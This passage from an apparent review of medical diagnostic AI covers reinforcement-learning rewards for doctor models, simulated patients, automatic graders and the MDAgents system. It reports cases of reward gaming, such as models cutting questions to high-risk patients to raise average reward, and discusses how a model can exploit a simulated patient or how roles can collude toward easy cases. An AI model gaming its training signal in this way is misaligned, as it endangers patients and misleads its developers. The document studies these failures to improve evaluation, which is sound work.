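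In a third task, about repeat prescriptions, Murphy and Saenz first taught the model to question patients carefully by showing it good examples. Reinforcement learning then undid much of that training. With the decision-only reward, the average score rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but the score on high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. With question credit, the high-risk score was only slightly better, at 0.043. Most patients were at low risk, so the easiest way to raise the average was to ask everyone fewer questions.

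The training material has to include examples of rare emergencies from the start. When the researchers removed all of these examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no successful attempts to strengthen.

### What recent systems reward

Developers of larger systems have balanced these rewards differently. *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DoctorAgent-RL, which starts with a small Qwen model. The model imitates 1,000 example dialogues and then practises on a simulated patient. Murphy and Saenz report that the reward depends on the diagnosis, the information the model gathers and its compliance with the consultation format. Each practice interview has a random length limit, so the model must learn to ask the important questions first.

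*Baichuan-M2* (2025) pairs a simulated patient with a second program that writes marking criteria as the conversation develops. According to Liévin and colleagues, it scores fragments of a conversation rather than the whole encounter. Its successor, *Baichuan-M3* (2026), has separate checks for adherence to clinical guidelines and for factual accuracy, so that a fluent but false statement cannot earn a high score. Liévin and colleagues say its training has four stages, from questioning to diagnosis, each with its own reward.

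*TrustMed-RL* (2026) strengthens the training signal when a correct diagnosis is also based on evidence from the consultation, but gives no separate reward for gathering evidence. This avoids rewarding a model for collecting facts it does not need. It also means a useful question gets no reward if the diagnosis is wrong.

Google's ResidencyRL, from August 2026, scores the complete encounter. Google trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 invented cases, with another copy of the model playing the patient. The doctor model must also write up the case, choose a level of urgency and propose a management plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro then grades the result. The positive part of the score runs from 0 to 3. Diagnosis counts for two ninths of it, management for three ninths, and history-taking, communication, documentation and conversational style for one ninth each.

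Safety failures reduce the score sharply. In cases designed to provoke mistakes, the model loses 3 points for missing a warning sign, which can cancel out a perfect consultation. It loses 2 points for missing a critical screening question. Unlike a reward based on information gain, this one encourages the model to ask about rare but deadly diseases.

In one training case, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips. She recently started lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can cause dangerous swelling, but the simulated patient may reveal this only if the doctor asks exactly which drug she takes. In the published example, the trained model asks for the name, identifies the drug as the cause and recommends emergency care.

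The developers tested the model on 200 new cases of the kind designed to provoke mistakes. All figures are percentages of cases.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis | 81.0 | 88.0 |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5 | 43.5 |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5 | 31.5 |
| Judged the case less urgent than it was | 4.0 | 4.5 |

On 200 ordinary cases, the share of good diagnoses rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%, which could be due to chance. The model's questioning changed more. Its score for asking about the patient's work and way of life rose from 1.31 to 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is still low. The typical interview also grew from about 18 to 23 turns during training. A penalty for interviews of 30 turns or more limited this growth. Without the penalty, the model went through long lists of symptoms instead of asking questions to test a particular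 diagnosis.

### How a model can exploit a simulated patient

Training strengthens any behavior that raises the score, including tricks that work only on the simulator. In ResidencyRL's history-taking cases, the patient holds back one decisive fact until the doctor asks a specific question about it, and never reveals it in response to open questions such as "Is there anything else I should know?" A model could learn that specific questions always work and open ones are useless. Real patients may be unable to answer a specific question because they have forgotten the name of a drug, and an open question may bring out a worry that isn't on any checklist.

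A model could exploit other patterns in the simulation in the same way. During training, it would have thousands of chances to learn what missing test results imply, the weakness that Chen and colleagues pointed out. If the simulated patient always tells the truth, the model has no reason to learn to check an unlikely answer.

The risk may be greater when related models fill all the roles, as the Gemini models do in ResidencyRL. The doctor model may learn phrases that the patient model handles well or that the grader scores highly. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, warn that simulated speakers can "collude toward easy cases". Training can easily produce such shortcuts, as when Murphy and Saenz's models learned to ask a single question because doing so raised their average reward.

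Variety makes a simulator harder to exploit. ResidencyRL's patients differ in personality, medical knowledge and willingness to talk. Some play down their symptoms, and the most difficult deceive the doctor model over several turns. The patient model also has no access to the doctor model's private reasoning or the marking criteria, so it cannot accidentally confirm a suspected diagnosis.

### Does the skill carry over?

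A model that has learned to question patients should also do better with patients it did not train on. Apartsin and Aperstein found that most studies of models trained on artificial clinical conversations evaluate them on more artificial conversations, which does not test this well. They also found that evidence from real conversations is only beginning to accumulate.

BED-LLM kept its advantage when a different language model answered the questions, so the advantage did not depend on both sides making the same assumptions. The test was limited, though, because the answers still came from a language model playing a game.

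ResidencyRL has the broadest evidence of transfer among the trained systems described here. Its developers tested it on 120 cases from AMIE Mx, an earlier Google simulation in which each patient returns for two further visits. The score for management reasoning rose from 80.1% to 88.4%, and the score for communication with patients rose from 83.7% to 92.2%. The combined score for diagnosis and management barely changed, from 90.4% to 90.7%. Training therefore improved how the model conducted these consultations more clearly than it improved the conclusions it reached. The test and its automatic grader came from the same company as ResidencyRL, so this is a weaker check than a test on an independent simulator.

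Liévin and colleagues also report improvements on two outside tests, AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD, but describe them only as consistent in direction. Clinicians who did not know which model was which also compared 97 pairs of consultations. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of cases and for the completeness of the information it gathered in 90.7%. Both versions worked inside a larger system that experts had already tuned, so the training added something that good instructions had not. The clinicians' preference cannot be an effect of the automatic grader, but the developers still call for tests with real patients.

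There is less evidence from interviews with people. According to Liévin and colleagues, DoctorAgent-RL's questioning was validated on real patients. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) tested the trained model and the original in the same OSCE, with clinicians playing the patients and no limit on the number of turns. Other developers could copy this design, which prevents a model from relying on a simulator's habits, although clinicians know better than most patients which details a doctor needs to hear.

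## Can the simulated patients and the automatic graders be trusted?

Simulated patients can keep closely to a medical record, but there is much less evidence that they talk and behave like real patients. Automatic graders usually agree with people about whether a diagnosis matches the record, but they are less reliable at judging why a diagnosis went wrong. The choice of marking rule can also change a score by several points.

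### What a good simulated patient has to do

A simulated patient needs three separate properties:

- Faithfulness: its answers agree with the case record.
- Controlled disclosure: it reveals only what the doctor model asks about.
- Resemblance: it talks and behaves like a real person.

Suppose the doctor model asks the man with chest pain whether anything eases it. "Pain is relieved by leaning forward" is faithful and answers only the question, but it sounds like a line from a medical record. A real patient might say that he slept in an armchair last night and leave the doctor to work out why. "Leaning forward helps, and my ECG is abnormal" is also faithful, but it gives a test result that the doctor didn't ask for. "Nothing helps" sounds realistic but is false.

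### Faithfulness to the record

In MediQ, Li and colleagues compared three designs for the simulated patient, all using GPT-3.5. The direct version received the patient's record and the question, with no other instructions. The instructed version was told to answer truthfully from the record alone, and to decline if the record held no answer. For the fact-selection version, the researchers broke the record into single facts, and the model picked the ones that answered the question.

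| Patient design | Factuality (%) | Relevance (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.9 | 75.5 |
| Instructed | 62.8 | 78.6 |
| Fact selection | 89.1 | 79.9 |

Factuality is the share of statements in the patient's replies that the record supports. To measure relevance, the researchers turned each fact in a record into a question and calculated how close in meaning the patient's reply was to the original fact.

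Fact selection works best because it gives the model little opportunity to write anything new. The instructed patient sometimes drew its own conclusions from the record instead of reporting its contents. A patient that picks from a list can still choose the wrong fact, but the fact will be true. The direct version sometimes replied only "Yes" or "No", which left no statement to compare with the record, so its low score does not mean that 44% of its answers were false.

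Medical students checked the answers of AI Hospital's patient, also GPT-3.5, and accepted 98.1% to 99.7% of them. This doesn't show that it was more truthful than MediQ's patient, which scored 89.1%, because the two measures differ. A person can accept a bare "yes" as agreeing with the record, whereas MediQ's automatic check requires support for each statement.

A simulated patient can also agree with its record while adding details that the record lacks. *PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) builds patient profiles from the records of real emergency visits. When Llama 3.3 70B played the patient, 98.1% of its statements on topics in the profile agreed with it, but about 39% of the sentences that conveyed information included at least one detail that the profile lacked. *PatientSim* allows this so that the conversation can continue when a doctor asks about something the profile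 leaves out. Four clinicians rated the plausibility of the added details at 3.91 out of 4 on average.

A detail that the simulated patient invents can mislead the doctor model even if it is plausible. If the man's profile contains no family history and he says that his father died of a heart attack at 50, a heart attack becomes a more likely diagnosis. The same patient could also give two doctor models different invented details, and their scores would no longer be comparable.

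Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSim*, try to block such inventions with a fact-checker that reads each reply before the doctor model receives it:

1. A language model writes the patient's reply from the record, without access to the diagnosis.
2. The checker splits the reply into separate medical claims. For each one, it looks up the five closest entries in an index of medical terms and their everyday synonyms.
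3. It compares the claims with the patient's full record. It accepts "my blood pressure pill" from a patient who takes metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure, but rejects "my diabetes pill" if the record mentions neither diabetes nor a drug for it.
4. If it rejects a claim, the patient model rewrites the reply, up to twice. After that, the program substitutes a noncommittal answer.

Without the checker, the rate of invented content was 24.2%. A checker that relied on instructions alone reduced it to 17.8%, and the full version reduced it to 6.7%. The paper describes the first figure as a share of replies and the last as a share of conversations, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear. A physician and a nurse labelled 200 claims. The checker caught 71 of the 79 invented claims and wrongly rejected 5 of the 121 true ones.

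### Disclosure and the talkative patient

If a simulated patient recites its whole script at the first open question, the doctor model gets nearly the same information as in the static setting, where it is given the case up front. The gathering loss, which is the drop in diagnostic accuracy when the model has to collect the information itself, then shrinks even if the model asks questions badly.

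A partial leak is harder to notice. Suppose a simulated patient gives three facts in reply to an open question but only one in reply to a specific question. A doctor model that keeps saying "Tell me more" will collect facts three times as fast as one that asks precise questions. The ranking of the models then depends partly on how the simulator answers open questions.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?*, measured disclosure with a benchmark called SPBench. It contains 58 cases from two training manuals for standardised patients, along with the dialogues printed there. Each simulated patient receives the physician's questions from the manual in their original order. GPT-4o then scores the answers on eight criteria:

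- understanding of the question
- agreement with the case
- controlled disclosure
- completeness
- logical coherence
- natural language
- consistency from one turn to the next
- demeanour

The human actors in the manuals scored 98.53 out of 100 for controlled disclosure. GPT-4o scored 88.89 when it played the patient without special software, so it volunteered more information than the actors did.

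The researchers' own simulator, EasyMED, scored 98.18. One of its models assigns each question to one of 31 types, such as the main complaint or the onset of symptoms. A second retrieves the matching fact from the record and puts it into the patient's words. Like MediQ's fact selection, this separates the choice of a fact from its wording.

It is less clear how much developers can achieve with instructions alone. According to the paper's text, asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step made it volunteer more information and lowered its disclosure score, but the paper's table shows the score rising from 96.04 to 96.63.

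A patient who volunteers nothing is unrealistic too. In *TeleMedBench*, the patient has a list of concerns and can introduce at most one new topic in an ordinary turn, and only when the conversation has reached a suitable point. It chooses which images to share from file names and dates alone, so it cannot describe what a scan shows. These rules limit what the patient discloses but still let it raise a worry unprompted. However, a doctor model's score then depends partly on what the patient volunteered, so the test is less suitable for measuring how well the model asks questions.

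### Do simulated patients resemble real people?

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models with human actors, using 21 transcripts (1,095 exchanges) in which clinicians interviewed the actors about breathing problems. The researchers gave each model the patient's details and the clinician's original lines, then compared its replies with the actors'.

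Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the actors in what they said, but a simulated patient can report the right facts and still not talk like a person. The actors averaged 12.9 words per turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o were close to that, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0 words and Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, averaged 89.7. The actors used 1.12 fillers and other interjections per turn. Every model used fewer, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the closest at 0.96. The models also stayed closer to the subject of each question than the actors did.

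Real patients digress and give partial answers, which makes more work for the doctor. If simulated patients always answer the exact question, a test of diagnosis doesn't measure whether the doctor model notices when an answer misses the point.

The models' replies also sounded more distressed than the actors'. An automatic classifier labelled 69.3% of the actors' replies as neutral. The models' share was 18.3 percentage points lower, and the classifier found more fear, disgust and sadness in their replies. This result is hard to interpret because the classifier also found disgust in 13.5% of the actors' replies, and it may have been reacting to descriptions of phlegm. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues did not check any of their measures against the opinions of clinicians or students. They also compared the models with actors, who may not talk as sick people do.

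On SPBench, EasyMED's simulated patients scored almost as high overall as human actors, at 96.98 against 97.33. But the grader, GPT-4o, also rated EasyMED's language as more natural than the actors', at 97.48 against 95.10. It may have mistaken fluent text for natural speech. Two physicians reviewed 86 samples to check GPT-4o's scores, and Zhang and colleagues report a strong correlation with expert ratings. The dialogues came from printed manuals, though, and editors may have tidied them. The questions were also fixed in advance, so the benchmark doesn't test how a simulated patient would handle the odd or repetitive questions that doctor models sometimes ask.

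PatientSim tries to make its patients differ by combining six personalities (impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive, talkative and neutral) with three levels of language ability and two levels of memory. That gives 36 personas, and a highly confused patient makes 37. Four clinicians held 108 conversations with these patients, typically lasting 10 to 15 minutes, and rated them 3.89 out of 4 on average.

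Because the clinicians had read each persona before they rated it, their scores mainly show that the model followed its instructions. A blind comparison with real patients would have been a harder test. The simulator covers only five diseases, which Kyung and colleagues chose partly because a doctor can tell them apart from the patient's history alone. Most of the eight models they tried had trouble acting impatient or distrustful. The researchers suspect that the cause was safety training, which discourages hostile replies.

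PatientSim's personas control how patients communicate and what they remember. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) adds vague symptom description as a further trait, because real patients also tend to be imprecise about their symptoms and to omit useful details until someone asks.

People may also write to a chatbot differently from how they talk to a doctor. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, note that consumers increasingly use health chatbots to assess symptoms. Simulated patients for testing these chatbots would be better modelled on real conversations between patients and chatbots than on interviews with actors.

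### Patients who are hard to interview

VeriSim can give its simulated patients six barriers to communication: poor memory, limited health knowledge, strong anxiety, a rambling manner, reluctance to discuss embarrassing subjects, and a fixed belief about their illness that came from the internet. In the main test, Mansouri and colleagues gave each of 300 patients two of these barriers at mild to severe levels. Seven models interviewed every patient with and without the barriers. The table groups the models by their number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training.

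| Models | Accuracy with clear patients (%) | Accuracy with difficult patients (%) | Loss (points) | Increase in conversation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, 70–72 billion parameters | 78.4–84.5 | 62.8–69.2 | 15.3–16.6 | 35–36% |
| Three models, 7–8 billion parameters | 58.0–64.2 | 33.5–41.8 | 21.6–24.5 | 49–55% |

The larger models lost about a fifth of their accuracy and the smaller ones more than a third. Extra training on medical text did little to reduce the loss. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may lose less.

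Rambling or off-topic replies misled the doctor model in 43.6% of the failures. In another 38.2%, it never clarified an everyday expression such as "sugar problems". In the rest, it diagnosed too early.

*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tested newer models and separated the behaviours more carefully, varying one at a time in a moderate and a severe form. Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient in 85 cases, and five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played the doctor. The table shows the results for the severe forms, averaged over the five doctor models.

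| Patient's behaviour | Accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 78.8 | – |
| Fabricates symptoms or details | 56.5 | −22.4 |
| Denies findings | 68.5 | −10.3 |
| Withholds facts | 68.9 | −9.9 |
| Dominates the conversation | 70.6 | −8.2 |
| Speaks incoherently | 81.2 | +2.4 |

Fabrication lowered accuracy by far the most, and it was the only behaviour that did so significantly for all five models. A false fact makes the wrong disease look more likely, and further questioning doesn't remove it, whereas a doctor model can often recover a withheld fact by asking more questions.

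In one case, a patient had fever, stiff muscles and confusion from a dangerous reaction to haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug. The simulated patient denied some findings and invented a headache and a sore neck. Four of the five models diagnosed meningitis. Claude Opus 4.6 asked which medicines the patient took, learned about the haloperidol and made the right diagnosis.

Some combinations of patient behaviors reduced accuracy more than their separate effects would predict. When the patient made up some facts and withheld others, average accuracy fell to 40.2%. In a case of vertigo caused by a harmless inner-ear problem, all five models were right when the patient did only one of these things, but four of them diagnosed a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain when the patient did both.

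Withholding may still cause more errors in practice because it is so common. Luo and colleagues cite research in which 60% to 81% of patients said they had withheld relevant information from a clinician. They say patients exaggerate or invent symptoms in 15% to 50% of clinical assessments, depending on the setting.

Results on unclear speech seem to differ between the two benchmarks, with no measurable harm in MedDialBench. One reason may be that MedDialBench's doctor models are newer. Another may be that VeriSim's barriers include denial and reluctance, so its patients withhold facts and also express them badly. Reply length may also matter. MedDialBench's incoherent patients talked a great deal and revealed slightly more than the cooperative ones, while VeriSim's patients are instructed to stay under 50 words.

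MedDialBench has no physical examinations or laboratory tests, so a doctor model cannot check a suspicious symptom against a blood result. That probably makes fabrication look more damaging than it would be in a clinic. In the vertigo case, however, one doctor model asked for a head-movement test and apparently received a positive result from the simulated patient, whose list of facts was supposed to exclude examination findings.

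The choice of patient model also matters, because a model that fails to act like a difficult patient will make the doctor models look more robust than they are. Before the main test, Luo and colleagues tried four models as the patient and counted how many of nine difficult behaviours each one carried out. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out all nine, and GPT-5.1 only two.

### How far graders agree with people

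Two graders can agree often by chance, especially if most answers deserve the same mark. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who each mark 90% of diagnoses as wrong would agree 82% of the time even if they marked at random. If they agree 91% of the time, their kappa is only 0.5, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

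VeriSim's grader first compares medical codes and synonyms, then uses a language model only for the cases that remain. It agreed with clinical evaluators on 96 of 100 pairs of diagnoses, with a kappa of 0.91. Mansouri and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 judge whether the simulated patients had told the truth. Claude's kappa with the physician and the nurse was 0.87, compared with 0.91 between the two clinicians. These are good results for fairly simple judgements, though they rest on the opinions of two people.

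A high kappa means less if both graders are language models, because they can make the same mistake. MedDialBench reports a kappa of 0.882 between Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3 Pro on whether a diagnosis is correct. In a pilot with 15 dialogues labelled by hand, three candidate graders all judged the diagnoses correctly, but their accuracy was 100%, 80% and 20% in deciding whether false or missing information from the patient had caused an error. Automatic explanations of why a model failed therefore need more checking than the diagnosis score does.

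### Lenient marking

Physicians can also disagree about how precise a diagnosis has to be. Ravenda and colleagues count partially correct diagnoses as successes, which is reasonable in many cases. But "pericarditis" is a poor answer for a patient with tuberculous pericarditis if the tuberculosis goes untreated as a result.

This rule helps weak models most, since most of their successes in that test were only partially correct. It may also hide some of the loss from having to gather information, because a model that never orders the decisive biopsy can still receive credit for naming the right family of diseases.

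Mansouri and colleagues measured how different marking rules affect scores. With clear patients, Qwen-2.5-72B scored 79.1% when its answer had to match the reference word for word, 84.5% under the usual rule, and 86.8% when a language model judged the answer. With difficult patients, its score was 14.9 to 15.3 points lower, depending on the rule. The difference between two conditions can therefore be more reliable than the scores themselves. However, the three rules differ mostly in how they treat wording, so this result does not show that giving credit for partially correct diagnoses would affect the difference as little.

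### When one model fills several roles

In Ravenda and colleagues' simulator, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite plays the patient, returns the test results and grades the diagnoses. It was also one of the seven doctor models. As the patient, it might interpret questions more accurately when they are phrased in its own style. It might also recognise its own names for tests more easily and grade its own descriptions of a disease more leniently.

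Gemini does not seem to have gained much from having a copy of itself as the patient, since its gathering loss was almost the largest of the seven. Favouritism in grading could still go unnoticed, because it would raise Gemini's static and interactive scores together and leave the loss about the same. The researchers also set the randomness of these three roles to zero, which makes verdicts more repeatable but does not remove any consistent bias in the grader.

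Other benchmarks have a similar problem. In PatientSim, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated eight models as patients, including itself, and gave itself the highest score for realism, 3.37 out of 4. That score may be fair, and Gemini gave Llama 3.3 70B the best average across all the criteria. Luo and colleagues used older models for the patient and grader than for the doctors. But the companies that made those two models also made some of the doctor models, so some similarities could remain.

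Replacing the model is a more direct check. When Mansouri and colleagues switched their simulated patient and fact-checker from Llama-3.1-70B to Qwen-2.5-72B, the rate of invented content rose only from 6.7% to 7.1%. This shows that the patient's truthfulness did not depend on one model, but not whether the doctor models would have kept the same scores or ranking.

### What to check before relying on a benchmark

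A reader should expect the developers of any such benchmark to answer these questions:

1. How often does the simulated patient contradict the record, and how often does it add something the record lacks? These should be separate figures, and people should have checked a sample.
2. How much of the case does the patient reveal in reply to one open question, such as "What brings you in today?"
3. What happens when the doctor model asks about something outside the record? "Unavailable", "normal" and an invented answer can lead to different diagnoses.
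4. Did the developers compare the patient with real patients, with actors or only with a language model's idea of realism? Did the raters know which was which?
5. How do the scores change when patients forget, withhold or misstate facts, and did the patient model actually behave as instructed?
6. Did physicians mark a random sample of diagnoses without knowing which model produced them or what the automatic grader decided? How often did the physicians agree with one another?
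7. What are the scores with and without credit for partially correct diagnoses?
8. Does the ranking stay the same when models from other companies play the patient and grade the answers?

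## How does MDAgents assign a case to one model or a team?

MDAgents (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) is a system that rates the complexity of a written medical question and then has either one language model or a team of them answer it. Its design follows medical practice, where a general practitioner handles a simple problem alone and refers a harder one to specialists. The specialists in MDAgents are copies of one model with different roles written into their instructions. In the main tests, that model was GPT-4, except for questions about videos, which went to Google's Gemini Pro.

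MDAgents receives a question that already contains the relevant facts, usually with a list of possible answers, so it always works in the static setting and never interviews a patient. But the team in AI Hospital had to collect its own findings before discussing them.

### The four steps

1. **Rate the question.** A moderator agent labels the question low, moderate or high in complexity. Its instructions define a low question as one that a general physician can answer without much help. A moderate question needs consultation with other specialists, and a high one needs specialists from several departments.
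2. **Recruit the agents.** A recruiter agent assigns one primary-care agent to a low question, a team of specialists to a moderate one, and a series of teams to a high one. It can also rank some specialists above others.
3. **Work on the question.** The primary-care agent sees three example questions and then answers at once. The specialist team holds a discussion. For a high question, an initial assessment team, several diagnostic teams and a final review team each write a report.
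4. **Decide.** For a low question, the primary-care agent's answer stands. Otherwise a final agent reads the discussion or the reports and chooses the answer.

It is unclear how much information passes between the teams working on a high-complexity question. The paper describes each team as building on the previous team's work, but its pseudocode gives each team only the original question.

### How the specialists reach agreement

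The discussion of a moderate question follows fixed rules:

1. Each specialist reads the others' opinions and decides whether to talk to anyone. If so, it chooses a colleague and sends a short argument for its view. These exchanges continue for a set number of turns.
2. The program compares the specialists' answers. If they agree, the discussion ends.
3. If they disagree, the moderator reads the discussion and writes feedback for each specialist, which then updates its opinion.
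4. A new round begins with the earlier conversation available, provided the specialists agree to continue and have not reached the maximum number of rounds.

The final agent then gives an answer even if the team never agreed. In an earlier version of the paper, *Adaptive Collaboration Strategy for LLMs in Medical Decision Making* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024), the researchers checked for consensus by hand.

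In one exam question that Kim and colleagues give as an example of moderate complexity, a five-year-old girl has had armpit and pubic hair for two months and is at an advanced stage of puberty. An ultrasound shows an ovarian mass, and a blood test shows raised oestrogen. The possible answers are a granulosa cell tumour, a Sertoli-Leydig tumour, McCune-Albright syndrome and early puberty with no known cause.

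The paper does not include a discussion of this question, so this example is invented. The recruiter calls a children's hormone specialist, a gynaecologist and a radiologist. In the first round, the hormone specialist and the radiologist choose the granulosa cell tumour, which often produces oestrogen. The hair growth leads the gynaecologist to choose the Sertoli-Leydig tumour, which more often produces male hormones. The answers differ, so the moderator asks the gynaecologist to explain the raised oestrogen and the other two to explain the hair growth. In the second round, the gynaecologist switches, all three agree, and the final agent correctly answers "granulosa cell tumour".

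The question already contained the ultrasound and hormone test results, so nobody on this team had to think of ordering either test. MDAgents therefore has no chance to omit a necessary test, as GPT-4 often did in AI Hospital. If the question had left out the oestrogen result, the specialists could have discussed the case for several rounds without learning it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions leave out the exchange with the patient on which real diagnosis often depends, and their conference slides list patient-doctor interaction as a direction for future research.

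### The original results

Kim and colleagues tested MDAgents on ten collections of questions and compared it with 14 other methods, six that used a single agent and eight that used a group. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for MDAgents, the best single-agent method and the best group method.

| Benchmark | Material | Best single agent | Best group | MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
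| MedQA | US licensing exam questions | 83.9 | 81.3 | 88.7 |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 63.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| DDXPlus | Invented patients | 72.7 | 68.4 | 77.9 |
| SymCat | Invented symptom records | 88.7 | 91.9 | 93.1 |
| JAMA | Difficult published cases | 71.0 | 70.0 | 70.9 |
| MedBullets | Exam-style clinical questions | 76.0 | 77.0 | 80.8 |
| Path-VQA | Pathology images | 61.4 | 62.1 | 65.3 |
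| PMC-VQA | Images from research papers | 53.4 | 42.6 | 56.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 53.4 | 53.5 | 55.9 |
| MedVidQA | Medical videos | 49.2 | 57.8 | 56.2 |

MDAgents had the highest score on seven of the ten benchmarks. On those seven, it led the next-best method by 1.2 points (SymCat) to 5.2 points (DDXPlus). On MedQA it was 4.8 points ahead of self-consistency, which samples several answers from one model and takes the most common. These scores came from 2023 models, so they are weak evidence of how much current models would gain from the same procedure.

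The paper's summary of the improvement is hard to interpret. The abstract gives a gain of "up to 4.2%" over earlier methods, but this matches none of the leads in the table, either in points or as a relative change. For DDXPlus, the paper reports an advantage of 7.2% over the best single agent, which is a relative gain, and 9.5% over the best group, which is a difference in points.

### Calls, time and money

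With three agents, MDAgents called the language model an average of 9.3 times per question. MedAgents, an older system in which specialists always discuss the question, needed 20.3 calls with five agents. Part of this difference comes from MDAgents' smaller team. In the earlier version of the paper, Kim and colleagues reported 13.6 calls for MDAgents with five agents, still a third fewer than MedAgents. Self-consistency with one model needed 6.0 calls.

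Questions rated low, which go to a single agent, took 14.7 seconds on average, while those rated moderate took 95.5 seconds and those rated high took 226. The moderator rated 64% of the text questions as high. If these times apply to the text questions, they took at least 150 seconds on average, about ten times as long as a single agent's answer. Routing can save time only when the moderator sends many questions to the single agent, as it did with the videos, 87% of which it rated low.

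Kim and colleagues also estimated the cost of running every test question in nine of the benchmarks with GPT-4. MDAgents would have cost about $173,000, compared with $59,000 for one model reasoning step by step. Most of that cost came from a few very large benchmarks. The whole MedQA test would have cost $172 with MDAgents, or about 14 cents per question.

### Does the moderator choose the right level?

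To test the complexity check, Kim and colleagues took 25 MedQA questions and had MDAgents answer each one ten times at every level. The level with the most correct answers counted as the best for that question. The moderator chose the best level with a probability of 0.81, the middle one with 0.11 and the worst with 0.08. The expected accuracy on a question is therefore:

accuracy = 0.81 × p(best) + 0.11 × p(middle) + 0.08 × p(worst)

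Here p is the chance of a correct answer at each level. If p is 90%, 70% and 50% at the three levels, the moderator's choices give an expected accuracy of 84.6%, compared with 70% for picking a level at random.

The figure of 0.81 is uncertain. Kim and colleagues report a spread of 0.29. If that is the standard deviation between questions, the true average could plausibly lie between about 0.69 and 0.93, so the paper's conclusion that the probability is "at least 80%" is too strong. Ten attempts per level are also too few to distinguish an 80% success rate from a 90% one. The earlier version reports the same probabilities and spreads for 10 questions instead of 25. Adding 15 questions would almost certainly have changed at least one of these figures, so one of the two sample sizes is probably wrong.

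A second experiment compared the moderator's choices with assigning every question the same complexity level. On text questions, adaptive routing scored 81.2%, compared with 64.2% when every question was treated as low complexity, 71.6% as moderate, and 65.8% as high. Adaptive routing beat the best fixed level by nearly ten points, a large gain that requires the three routes to fail on different questions and the moderator to predict which route will work.

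The low score for the single-agent route is puzzling, though. That route is almost the same as showing one model a few examples, which averaged 72.2% on the six text benchmarks in the main results. If the routing experiment used the same questions, its single-agent route scored eight points lower than expected, and part of the apparent benefit of routing comes from a weak comparison. On text questions, the fixed low level came a close second to adaptive routing in the earlier version but last in the later one.

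The moderator's complexity ratings also differ from human judgements. Kim and colleagues describe two of the image collections as moderately complex. They describe MedQA and DDXPlus as low in complexity, partly because they contain only text, and PubMedQA as low because its answer format is simple. The moderator rated most text questions high and 55% of the image questions low.

Three physicians rated 50 MedQA questions on the same three levels, and the models' ratings were almost unrelated to the physicians' majority view. The correlations ranged from −0.09 for GPT-4o mini to 0.11 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The physicians also hardly agreed with one another, with an agreement score of about 0.27 out of 1 and a margin of error that included zero. Kim and colleagues call this moderate agreement, although it would be poor by common guidelines.

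This mismatch weakens the analogy with a general practitioner who knows when to refer a patient. The routing may still work, since the best route for a language model may have little to do with how hard a doctor finds the question.

### What review and retrieval added

Kim and colleagues also measured how two additions, a review by the moderator and MedRAG, affected the scores. MedRAG searches medical texts and gives the agents relevant passages. The scores are averages across all the benchmarks.

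| Version | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MDAgents | 71.8 | – |
| With retrieved literature | 75.2 | 3.4 |
| With moderator review | 77.6 | 5.8 |
| With both | 80.3 | 8.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 11.8% is relative; the score rose 8.5 points, from 71.8 to 80.3. The paper also describes the two additions as synergistic, but that combined gain is slightly less than the sum of their separate gains, 9.2 points.

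The ten main scores average 72.0%, close to the 71.8% in the first row. The main results therefore probably come from the version without moderator feedback or retrieved literature, even though the published algorithm includes moderator feedback. None of the single-agent methods received retrieved literature, so the experiment cannot show whether it helps a team more than it helps a single model.

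Another experiment tested agents working in sequence or in parallel on high-complexity image questions. Agents working in sequence scored 39% without discussion and 45% with it, while agents working in parallel scored 56% and 59%. Discussion therefore added 3 to 6 points, and working in parallel added 14 to 17. This raises doubts about the design of the high route, which the paper describes as a sequence of teams. When the number of agents was varied, accuracy peaked at 83.5% with three.

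### What 50 questions can show

Each main score comes from a sample of only 50 questions. A score on a random sample differs from the method's true accuracy by chance, and the standard error measures how large that difference typically is. For accuracy p and n questions:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of MDAgents' accuracy on MedQA is √(0.887 × 0.113 / 50), or 4.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 80% to 97%. MDAgents scored 4.8 points higher than self-consistency, a lead roughly equal to that standard error. Self-consistency's score has a standard error of 5.2 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 6.9 points.

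If both methods answered the same questions, their errors are not independent, because an easy sample helps both. Only the questions on which they disagree then matter for the comparison. A lead of 4.8 points is between two and three questions out of 50. Suppose that in one run MDAgents correctly answered three questions that self-consistency missed, and self-consistency answered none that MDAgents missed. If the methods were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and all three would favour the same method one time in four. Some disagreements would probably favour self-consistency, which would make the evidence for MDAgents even weaker.

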